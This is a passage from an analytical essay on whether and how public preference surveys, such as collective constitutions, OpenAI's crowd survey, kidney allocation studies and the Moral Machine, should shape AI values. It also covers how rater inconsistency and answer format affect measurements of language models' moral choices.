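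The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of this constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. In tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and did about as well at language and maths. The model remained an experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

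OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about concrete responses instead of general statements. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each saw 5 to 20 prompts for which people may disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their choices. The researchers had generated three of the four to reflect different opinions.

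Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. The model's rankings matched those of participants about 80% of the time. They differed most often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained the model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

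Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience about any politician or party. Many participants also wanted models to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass political targeting. It postponed another popular change, allowing erotica for consenting adults. Nobody asked the participants whether they approved of the final proposals.

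Votes on statements produce a rule directly, but a participant can agree both that an AI should answer freely and that it should avoid all harm, without deciding which matters more. Rankings show what people want when such aims conflict in a particular response, but researchers have to guess the rule behind them. OpenAI also notes that participants judged each case in isolation. They could support erotica, for example, without weighing it against children's safety.

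*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used another part of the same OpenAI survey to find out why participants ranked the responses as they did. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own. The researchers published about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and a shorter version that keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt.

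The shorter version is easier to use, but it hides disagreements. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should give relevant Islamic context, and another was that it should avoid religious commentary unless the user wanted it. None of the four criteria in the shorter version mentions religion.

To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank fresh responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. Guessing would be right half the time on either measure, so the criteria explain some of what people wanted, but they predict the crowd's average ranking better than they predict one person's preferences.

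### How ratings become a reward

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each response a score, r. The training usually uses the logit formula from the kidney surveys, with r in place of a patient's utility.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Nobody lists the features in advance, so the model learns whichever properties of the text predict those choices, and these may include some the raters would not endorse.

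Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealised mathematics, this multiplies the odds of giving response A instead of B by

e^((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A, and that the model was equally likely to give either response before training. The difference in scores is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 1, the model will give A 60% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model will give A 98% of the time. A modest majority among raters can therefore become an almost invariable habit in the model.

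### Whether the ratings reflect preferences

The calculation assumes that the 60% had a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often don't, and that developers should check this before deciding how to combine the ratings. They distinguish four sources of a rating:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one.
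- A *constructed preference* is one the rater forms on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the task.
- A *genuine preference* stays much the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

Their evidence comes from two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

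These proportions are weak evidence about ratings in general, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent answers and classified them by judgement. It is also unclear how common such answers are, because the paper reports large differences in 20% of closely matched PRISM pairs in its main text, but in 55% of them in an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help with dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

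Such inconsistency does not always affect the average. On a pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48 and 49. On the reactor pair, 24% of raters did so, and the averages were 80 and 65. Collecting more ratings would average out the inconsistency on the software pair, but would not remove the 15-point gap on the reactor pair. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters might reasonably disagree. One reactor prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms". The other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which may sound less reckless.

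Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent ratings skew in one direction, so they can't be treated as random noise. Less consistent raters scored prompts 13 points lower for harm on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

This result is weaker than it looks, because it relies on a different measure of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a person's scores varied across *different* prompts on one theme with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. A careful rater who considers some questions about privacy harmless and others dangerous could count as inconsistent. Some of the 13 points may reflect the difference between people who condemn a whole subject and people who judge each prompt on its merits. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

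They added a small wording study of their own, with 15 participants. For two pairs of prompts with the same meaning, the average harm score shifted by 17.7 points, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair. About 13% of participants (two people) gave scores at least 15 points apart on either pair. These figures are hard to reconcile. The reported mean and spread imply that the average score for one pair shifted by about 26 points. Even if two people moved across the whole scale, everyone else would have had to move almost 15 points in the same direction to produce that shift. Even without this problem, a study of 15 people and two pairs could show that wording sometimes matters, but not how often.

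Regardless of these numbers, developers could repeat or reword a small share of the items in any set of ratings, as the kidney researchers did. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A 75% of the time may have a real but weak preference, which is reasonable to train on. A few repeated items would help distinguish this person from someone who was guessing.

### Giving models the kidney questions

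Researchers have also used the kidney surveys to test language models. Dickerson and colleagues presented their comparison, led by Hadi Hosseini of Pennsylvania State University, at a conference in June 2026. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models almost always chose the same patient as most people. They diverged from most people when the patients differed only in how many dependants they had. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, tended to choose the patient with fewer. The models' answers also varied less than people's. People chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while each model departed from its own most common answer between 0.2% and 6% of the time.

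That last comparison sets 60 runs of one model against the answers of many people. A model that gives the same answer in all 60 runs is more like one consistent person than a public in unusual agreement, and individuals are also very consistent on easy pairs. Dickerson and colleagues reply that many users consult the same deployed model, so its answers should reflect the range of human judgements. A developer could accept the data but reject this claim about what a model ought to do.

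The researchers also gave each model Freedman and colleagues' 28 pairs, with 30 runs per model. Every model agreed with people about the two highest-ranked and two lowest-ranked patients, but several chose by a single feature. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the one who rarely drank. People gave most weight to age, but ranked a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank above a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. A model that chooses by one feature can agree with the public on most pairs but never makes such an exception.

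When the researchers added a coin flip as an option, the models almost never used it. The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human answers. With two options, the models' accuracy at predicting other answers from the same people rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers reached 78%, so the language models' general knowledge gave them no advantage.

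With the coin included, the trained models began to flip it, but more than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the flips that people made. These error rates are less damning than they sound, because flipping at random would also produce many errors. If people flip the coin 30% of the time, as they did in McElfresh and colleagues' first study, about 70% of a model's random flips would be wrong. The prompts also described the patients but not the respondent, so they gave a model no information about which of 132 people it was supposed to imitate.

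### How the answer format changes a model's choices

These models rarely flipped a coin, but models do decline to choose in other formats. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Some questions asked which of two values mattered more, and others described dilemmas in which the values conflicted. The forced format required the model to pick a side, while the expanded format also let it answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

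In the expanded format, models gave one of these neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions. The difference from the kidney study may come from the wording, the subject or the models. A coin flip still allocates the kidney, whereas "Depends" leaves the question open. However, Dickerson and colleagues also offered "I need more information" as an alternative to the coin flip, and their models rarely chose that either. A low rate of coin flips therefore doesn't by itself show that models can't express indecision.

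Mahajan and colleagues then ranked the 16 values twice for each model, once from the abstract questions and once from the dilemmas. They measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When neither kind of question allowed neutral answers, the correlation varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, which the researchers discarded, that model's correlation rose to about 0.7. When both kinds of question allowed them, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

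The answers allowed could thus determine whether a researcher reports that a model's choices match its stated values. Many models gave so many neutral answers to the dilemmas that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking, so the final drop doesn't prove that the models contradicted themselves.

Order matters too. Dickerson and colleagues changed how they presented the 14 kidney questions and counted how often a model's preferred patient changed. These are the results for four of the nine models:

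| Model | Each question asked separately | Questions shuffled | Patient B described first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the changes were on questions where the patients differed in dependants, which is also where the models diverged most from people. The single-feature habits also varied with the prompt. In the 28-pair test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when the prompt included their previous answers, but reversed that order when each question came alone, so it would be a mistake to describe either habit as the models' values.

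Researchers usually correct for order effects by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results, but this can create a preference that was not there. Wasson and colleagues asked models which of two moral violations was worse and found that order often changed the ranking. In one set, reversing the pairs moved physical harm from the worst of seven kinds of violation to the second least bad. When they averaged over both orders and six levels of severity, four of the five models had neat and very similar rankings. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

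Yes-or-no questions have further problems. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas, using 1.35 million questions. If a model has a settled view and answers "yes" to "Do you approve?", it should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?". Huang measured departures from this pattern on a scale where 0 means the answers mirror each other and −1 means the model answers "no" to both.

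With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91. By also reversing the printed order of "yes" and "no", Huang attributed −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position. GPT-5.6 Luna scored −0.08 and would have passed this test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B and balanced everything else, Luna showed a strong tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed (+0.42). Reversing the order of the answers can't reveal this tendency, because one answer affirms the proposal in either order.

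Huang also let models state a decision in their own words and had a second model record it. Two recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and the decisions correlated closely with those from a separate set of rating scales (median correlation 0.87). This suggests that many models have fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, which a yes-or-no question can obscure.

Agreement between formats doesn't mean that choices in one case predict choices in another. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote 100 sets of seven outcomes, each better than the last in one respect, and had models compare every outcome with 30 fixed alternatives in both orders. A better outcome should win at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of cases with reasoning off and 59% with reasoning on. The test is strict, since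 one small drop in win rate across the seven outcomes counts as a failure, but it can detect inconsistencies that balancing the order would miss.

### Comparing models with people

These effects make it easy to mistake a difference in format for a difference in values. Dickerson and colleagues' main test gave models the same layout as people, but it always showed Patient A first. In the earlier example of people who always click on the left, A got 64% of the vote although only 60% favoured A. If a model picks whichever patient is second in 10% of its runs, and favours A in 60% of the rest, A gets 54%. The ten-point gap between the people and the model would disappear if the researchers showed both orders equally often to each.

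The permitted answers can matter even more. In McElfresh and colleagues' first study, one group could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, and on the tenth question most of that group did. A model that always chose the more popular patient would behave identically in both cases, but it would match 90% of the answers from people who had to choose and only 35% of the answers from the group with the coin.

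The same problem affects training. If developers use only the forced answers, the model will learn that nine people in ten favour one patient, when more than half would rather have left the decision to chance. Rewarding the model for the more popular answer would make it favour that patient more strongly still. Developers could avoid this by training on answers from the group that could choose a coin flip, but they would need far more of these answers than the surveys have collected. They would also have to decide whether a model asked to choose a patient should ever answer with a coin flip.

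## Whether public preferences should guide AI values

Suppose a survey about kidney allocation avoids every problem described so far. Its sample matches the public, respondents can ask for equal treatment or abstain, their answers stay the same on reflection, and 60% want the kidney to go to the younger patient. The designer then knows what most people prefer, but still has to decide whether to build that preference into the system.

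In *Public Preferences About Fairness and the Ethics of Allocating Scarce Medical Interventions*, Persad (2017) distinguishes the descriptive question of how people believe doctors should allocate organs from the normative question of how doctors should allocate them. A survey can answer the first but does not directly answer the second. The debate is about what else, if anything, would connect the two.

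### The claim to be heard

The first argument for following public preferences is democratic. A system that allocates organs or steers cars has power over people who did not choose it, and in a democracy such people normally have a say. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) accept that agreement with public preferences counts in a policy's favour, though other reasons can outweigh it.

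They also doubt that anyone else is clearly better qualified. Philosophers don't agree on a theory to program into a machine, and most of their theories rest partly on intuitions about cases. Ignoring the public would therefore mean relying on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose judgments also change with the order of the questions. Paulo and colleagues cite the political philosopher David Miller, who thinks a theory of justice should be tested partly against everyday beliefs about justice.

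The democratic argument supports giving the public a part in choosing AI values more clearly than it supports requiring those values to match public preferences. A law that most people dislike can still be legitimate if their elected representatives passed it. A survey also gives people a much smaller part in the decision than a vote does, since respondents can't propose an alternative, hear objections or remove an official who misuses their answers.

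Designers could respect preferences more directly by letting each owner program their own car. Savulescu and colleagues reject this, citing earlier research in which 76% of respondents said cars should save the most lives. On a scale from 1 to 100, people's median willingness to buy a car was 19 if it would sacrifice them and 50 if it would protect them and their families. Owners would probably choose to protect themselves, and the pedestrians who bore the risk would have no say.

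### What popularity can't settle

John Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, attacks the Moral Machine on moral and legal grounds. He reconstructs its argument in four steps. First, researchers find out what the public prefers. Second, they use the results to claim popular acceptance and to assure buyers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, they presume that public agreement gives a moral licence. Fourth, they conclude that manufacturers may program a car to kill people outside it to save those inside. Harris thinks every step fails. In a passage quoted by Paulo and colleagues, he compares the approach to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer.

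Persad gives two reasons why popularity doesn't make a rule right. First, if it did, a society could never be mistaken about morality. When slavery was legal in the United States, many people would probably have denied scarce medical care to slaves, and they would have been wrong. Second, survey respondents who are asked who should get a kidney consider the patients and form a judgement, rather than looking up what other people think, so the survey itself depends on moral reasoning.

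Some preferences have to be excluded however popular they are. The Moral Machine did not ask visitors whether they would rather save people of their own ethnic group or religion. Savulescu and colleagues think many people would, and that policymakers should ignore this preference. Persad rules out allocating care by race, gender, national origin or religion because doing so deepens social divisions and threatens equal citizenship.

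The preference for people of high social status is an easier case. Awad and colleagues, in their reply to Bigman and Gray, call it extremely unlikely that policymakers would propose favouring such people, and visitors stopped favouring them once they could choose equality. A prejudice that people would still endorse after reflection is harder to deal with, because a better survey would not remove it.

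Harris also appeals to the law, citing an English case from 1884 in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate their cabin boy to save themselves and a companion. The court rejected necessity as a defence to murder. Paulo and colleagues reply that legislatures can change the law, and may consult the public when they do. They add that the sailors acted in an emergency, whereas legislators would be writing a general rule for accidents they expect. This answers the legal objection, but any new rule would still need a moral justification.

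Popularity might still be evidence of what is right. Persad mentions the *Condorcet jury theorem*, which implies that if each of 1,001 people independently has a 55% chance of judging a question correctly, the majority will be right 99.9% of the time. If that chance falls to 45%, the majority will be wrong just as often. The theorem therefore helps only if people are more often right than wrong, which critics dispute when they suspect a shared prejudice. It also assumes independent judgements, which are rare because people influence each other's opinions. Persad concludes only that an unpopular position deserves extra scrutiny.

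### Knowing public opinion without following it

The Moral Machine team mostly makes a more limited claim than the one Harris attacks. In the original paper, Awad and colleagues write that manufacturers and policymakers should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of public preferences. If people reject the rules built into self-driving cars, they may refuse to buy the cars or allow them on the roads, and would then lose the safety benefits.

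Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, agree that experts should settle ethical trade-offs rather than a referendum. They want experts to know public opinion so that the experts can accommodate it or prepare to explain why they haven't. They would also use public opinion to break ties when experts disagree. OpenAI took a similar approach when it surveyed people about its models' behaviour, then turned down a popular request for more tailored political content.

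The team was less cautious in the original paper, which ends by calling for the community to decide what is right and for machines to "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Harris's reading is uncharitable, but it has some basis in the text.

The usual survey questions are not ideal for predicting a backlash. Someone who would save a child over a pensioner might still accept a car that ignores age, and someone with no strong view today might be furious after a particular crash. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change once self-driving cars have killed identifiable people. To predict protests or boycotts, researchers would need to ask which rules people would not tolerate.

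Giving weight to backlash is also morally problematic because it can reward unreasonable opposition. Persad imagines a case in which people with certain diseases should be ineligible for transplants because they would benefit too little. Their families might resist so strongly that the policy worked less well, and a second-best policy might then be the only achievable one. But Persad warns that a flawed system is not necessarily preferable just because it is easier to introduce.

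Persad also describes a stronger reason to care about public views. Under John Rawls's idea of *public reason*, officials must justify basic laws with reasons they can expect others reasonably to accept. Officials who favour a lottery for medicines would have to justify it to people who reasonably prefer a queue, even if a lottery is morally best. To do so, they would need to know people's reasons as well as their choices, so Persad recommends interviews alongside questionnaires.

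### Testing preferences against ethical theories

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure, *collective reflective equilibrium in practice*, that gives the public more influence than this without letting the majority decide. It adapts Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. In the collective version, the judgements come from the public.

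Researchers first collect public views and discard answers that depend on wording, order or a passing mood. They also check that respondents understood the question and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population. Deliberators then compare the remaining preferences with several ethical theories and with existing principles and guidelines. A preference gains support from each theory that is consistent with it. Finally, the deliberators recommend a policy, which goes through the ordinary democratic process.

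Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this by applying three moral theories to self-driving cars. *Utilitarians* choose whatever produces the most wellbeing. *Contractualists*, in the simplified version used here, choose the rule people would want behind a veil of ignorance. *Kantians* hold that human dignity forbids sacrificing one person for another's benefit.

| Public preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Result |
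|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save women over men | Disagrees | Disagrees | Disagrees | Reject |
| Save the young | Agrees | Probably agrees, at least for large age gaps | Disagrees | Deliberate further |
| Save people without disabilities | Depends on how disability affects wellbeing | Perhaps for very severe disability | Disagrees | Gather more evidence |

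The procedure explains why a designer might follow one popular preference and reject another. In the first row, the public is nearly unanimous when the difference in numbers is large. In an earlier survey, 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives over one, and the other two wanted to toss a coin.

However, the agreement between utilitarianism and contractualism is weaker support than it would be if their arguments were independent. As in the footbridge case, someone who could turn out to be any of the people affected has the best odds of being saved under a rule that saves the larger group, which is also the utilitarian answer. Contractualists who reason this way are largely repeating the utilitarian argument. Savulescu and colleagues say a full exercise would include more theories.

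Adding theories creates a different difficulty: if deliberators can look for another theory whenever the first ones disagree with the public, they will seldom have to reject a popular view. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) considers a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each live another 20 years if saved. The public favours the 35-year-old, but utilitarians have no reason to, since the gain is the same. Savulescu suggests that the younger person may deserve priority for having had less life so far. That may be a good argument, but Savulescu concedes that it is not yet clear how to decide whether to revise the theory or the intuition.

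### Who does the screening

The deliberators can include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public. Citizens' juries may discuss the issues first, but a fairly small group makes the final recommendation. Savulescu and colleagues consider this unavoidable for technically complex policies, and say the group should represent the public instead of relying on its own intuitions.

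This screening is hard because it already requires moral judgements. In the earlier survey, respondents always favoured people without a disability, even when the disability was mild. A deliberator who thinks disability is just a difference would discard this preference as prejudice before considering the theories. Another, who thinks some disabilities make life go worse, would keep it for discussion. Evidence can narrow the disagreement. Savulescu and colleagues cite research showing that the public and doctors tend to misjudge what living with a disability would be like for them, and that disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives. But evidence about satisfaction doesn't settle how much an expected difference in wellbeing should affect who is saved.

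Savulescu and colleagues also want to correct stated preferences using behaviour. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while more than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. The two groups may differ, since women who would continue the pregnancy have less reason to take the test. Even a real gap between what people say and what they do wouldn't show which better reflects their values.

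The deliberators gain further power by choosing which theories to use. They could use the principles most popular with the public, or those that moral philosophers take most seriously. Savulescu and colleagues favour the second, partly to stop harmful but popular principles from returning at this stage. Critics could fairly object that this gives philosophers something close to a veto. An AI company that does the screening also has a conflict of interest, because it may find reasons to discard preferences that would cost it money.

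Publishing the steps would make such decisions easier to challenge. Savulescu's 2025 article describes a decision tree for allocating ventilators. The compulsory first step is to consider each patient's chance of survival and how long they would need the machine. If one group needs ventilation for six weeks and another for two, the same machines can treat three times as many people from the second group. Later steps are optional and might include holding a lottery or considering age or past injustice. Anyone who objects to a step can see where it enters the decision and propose a different one, though someone still has to choose between the proposals.

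### The German ethics code

The German transport ministry took a different approach in 2016, when it appointed a commission to write ethical rules for self-driving cars. Its 14 members included a former constitutional court judge, a Catholic bishop, several professors, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation. They consulted other experts but did not survey the public. Paulo and colleagues quote Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, on this choice. He sees nothing wrong with trusting specialists but thinks citizens should also have been able to state their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

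*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) puts human life above animals and property. It forbids any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, so a car may not sacrifice one person to save several others.

This follows a 2006 judgment by Germany's constitutional court on a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats the people sacrificed as mere instruments.

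The commission nevertheless allows manufacturers to program cars to reduce the total number of injuries, provided that this lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few people nobody can identify yet. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are in immediate danger and it can save only some of them.

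The ban on using age conflicts with the Moral Machine's results. It is a good test of how much authority a survey should have, because saving the young is popular in many surveys and also has serious defenders. Persad supports some priority for younger patients because they usually gain more years of life and because people who die young are worse off over their whole lives. A 24-year-old who will die in a year without treatment has had far less life than a 74-year-old who will die tomorrow.

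Age also differs from sex and race because most people are young and later old. A rule that favours the young could therefore give everyone more protection when young and less when old, so the commission's argument about shared benefits might support it. But people who are already old when the rule begins would get less protection without having had more when they were young, so the rule would not reduce everyone's risk equally. A car would also have to guess people's ages, which hospitals know for their patients.

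The public evidence is too weak to overturn the commission's ban. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine's results robust, partly because different groups of visitors tended to make the same choices and because pictures and written descriptions gave similar results. Neither comparison could reveal the effect of leaving out an equal-treatment option. When Bigman and Gray offered that option, only 22% chose to save the young in one study and 39% in another. A preference that depends this much on the answers offered should not pass the screening stage. The commission may still need to explain its rule to people who would save the child, but the surveys don't show that it went against a settled majority view.

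Germany later wrote the ban into its 2021 act on autonomous driving, under which a car that cannot avoid endangering human lives may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. Paulo and colleagues, writing in 2024, still describe the regulation of dilemmas as ambiguous. They also question the conservative reading of German criminal law, under which a car might have to let two people die because saving either would mean killing the other. They think letting both die is a lot to accept in order to keep the law free of blame.

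### Whether the dilemmas mislead

Some critics think these debates start from the wrong cases. In real driving, it is uncertain exactly who will die, the car may fail to recognise a pedestrian's age, and there are usually more than two options. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that philosophers never meant their dilemmas to certify that a machine's decisions are ethical, and that using them this way could be catastrophic. It accepts that dilemmas have other legitimate uses in machine ethics.

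In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues defend the simplification as a form of experimental control. A realistic crash has so many details that researchers couldn't tell which one influenced the answer. They also argue that one real dilemma could have a large effect on public trust, however rare such crashes are. Their best reply is that ordinary driving contains the same trade-offs in the form of small risks. A car passing between a lorry and a cyclist has to decide how much room to give each, and over millions of miles, these decisions affect who dies. They give an invented example:

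| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Both programs save 80 lives. Program A reduces deaths by 81% among passengers and 75% among cyclists, while Program B reduces them by 99% among passengers and 5% among cyclists. The German commission's condition that risk should fall equally for everyone favours Program A, although the victims are not known in advance under either program.

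The example shows that the problem is real, but also that the original dilemmas do little to solve it. An engineer who knows that people slightly prefer to save pedestrians over passengers still doesn't know how to divide 20 deaths between passengers and cyclists. Awad and colleagues accept this and describe the simple dilemmas as a starting point. Researchers could ask people directly about tables like this one.

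The objection is weaker in medicine. Hospitals must choose between patients when organs or ventilators run short, and they have time to examine each patient's records. Their predictions are still uncertain, but a survey question about two patients is much closer to a real decision than one about two groups in front of a car.

Critics also worry that the surveys change what people expect of the technology. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, argue that dilemmas lead people to think that choosing victims is a main task of self-driving cars, when everyday safety matters far more. In their study, 406 people rated from 0 to 1 how likely they would be to use a self-driving car after reading different descriptions. The average rating fell from 0.62 after a description of technical abilities to 0.38 after one of crashes. It later rose from 0.48 to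 0.68 after a description of the cars' benefits.

This shows that willingness to use the cars depends heavily on what people have just read, but not that dilemmas mislead them, because the descriptions contained different facts and everyone read them in the same order. Awad and colleagues report that their own surveys found no sign that seeing dilemmas put people off the technology. But people could remain willing to use the cars and still have false beliefs about what the cars can do. To test whether dilemmas cause such beliefs, researchers would need to show dilemmas to one randomly chosen group but not another, then ask both groups how the cars work.

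Tolmeijer and colleagues doubt that society will agree on what is right, so they recommend asking people what they consider unacceptable. This would help anticipate a backlash, and most of the German code's rules on dilemmas are also prohibitions. But knowing what people consider unacceptable would not be enough to program a car. A car barred from choosing by sex, status or age must still brake, swerve or stay on course, and the public may accept several of those actions even though they endanger different people.
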